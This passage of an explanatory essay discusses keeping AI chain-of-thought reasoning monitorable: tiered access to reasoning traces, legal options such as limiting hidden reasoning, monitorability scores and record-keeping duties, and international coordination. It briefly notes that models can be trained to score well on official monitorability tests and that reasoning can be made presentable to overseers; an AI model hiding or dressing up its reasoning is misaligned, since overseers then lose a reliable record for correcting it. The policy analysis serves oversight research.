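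People also disagree about who should see the reasoning. The Forum doesn't recommend publishing it, because public attention could push developers to make it presentable. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes different levels of access instead. Businesses that use AI in critical work would get full reasoning traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators could audit decisions. Limited access to raw records is the better compromise, because it lets outsiders check a company's claims without asking the company to prepare every chain of thought for the public.

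### Could a law preserve readable reasoning?

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a legal case for keeping AI systems open to scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. They argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that greater capability does not justify this loss. The argument is strong because investigators and courts need evidence of what happened and why, and an agent's reasoning may be the only record of why it acted.

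The most ambitious law to protect that record would ban or limit hidden reasoning, but lawmakers would struggle to define the term. Every language model does some computation that it doesn't write down, and a limit on the number of internal steps could prohibit a safe design while allowing a less monitorable one. A regulator would also need confidential details of a model's architecture to check compliance.

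A minimum monitorability score would be easier to write into law, but developers might then train their models to do well on the official test. Anwar and colleagues warn that a good score can give false confidence if the reasoning would fail with another monitor or in actual use. Testers would need to keep some tests secret and replace them as models improve.

A ban on grading the reasoning would be hard to enforce too. Anthropic's largest error affected three models, and OpenAI found its own errors only by scanning past training runs. A regulator without access to records of those runs would have little chance of finding such errors. A ban could also prevent the training that Anwar and Fu test, which optimizes the reasoning to make it more informative.

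The more practical legal duties would be to keep raw transcripts for a fixed period, record which graders could see the reasoning, test for accidental exposure, and report serious failures to a regulator. A regulator could check each of these without deciding which model design is best. These duties would still cost money and create stores of sensitive data, and a company could secretly break them.

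Under national rules, a developer in a strict country may also lose customers to one elsewhere that offers a faster or cheaper model with less readable reasoning. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Coordination would reduce the disadvantage of acting first, but governments would need to agree on what to measure and let inspectors examine training records that companies guard closely.
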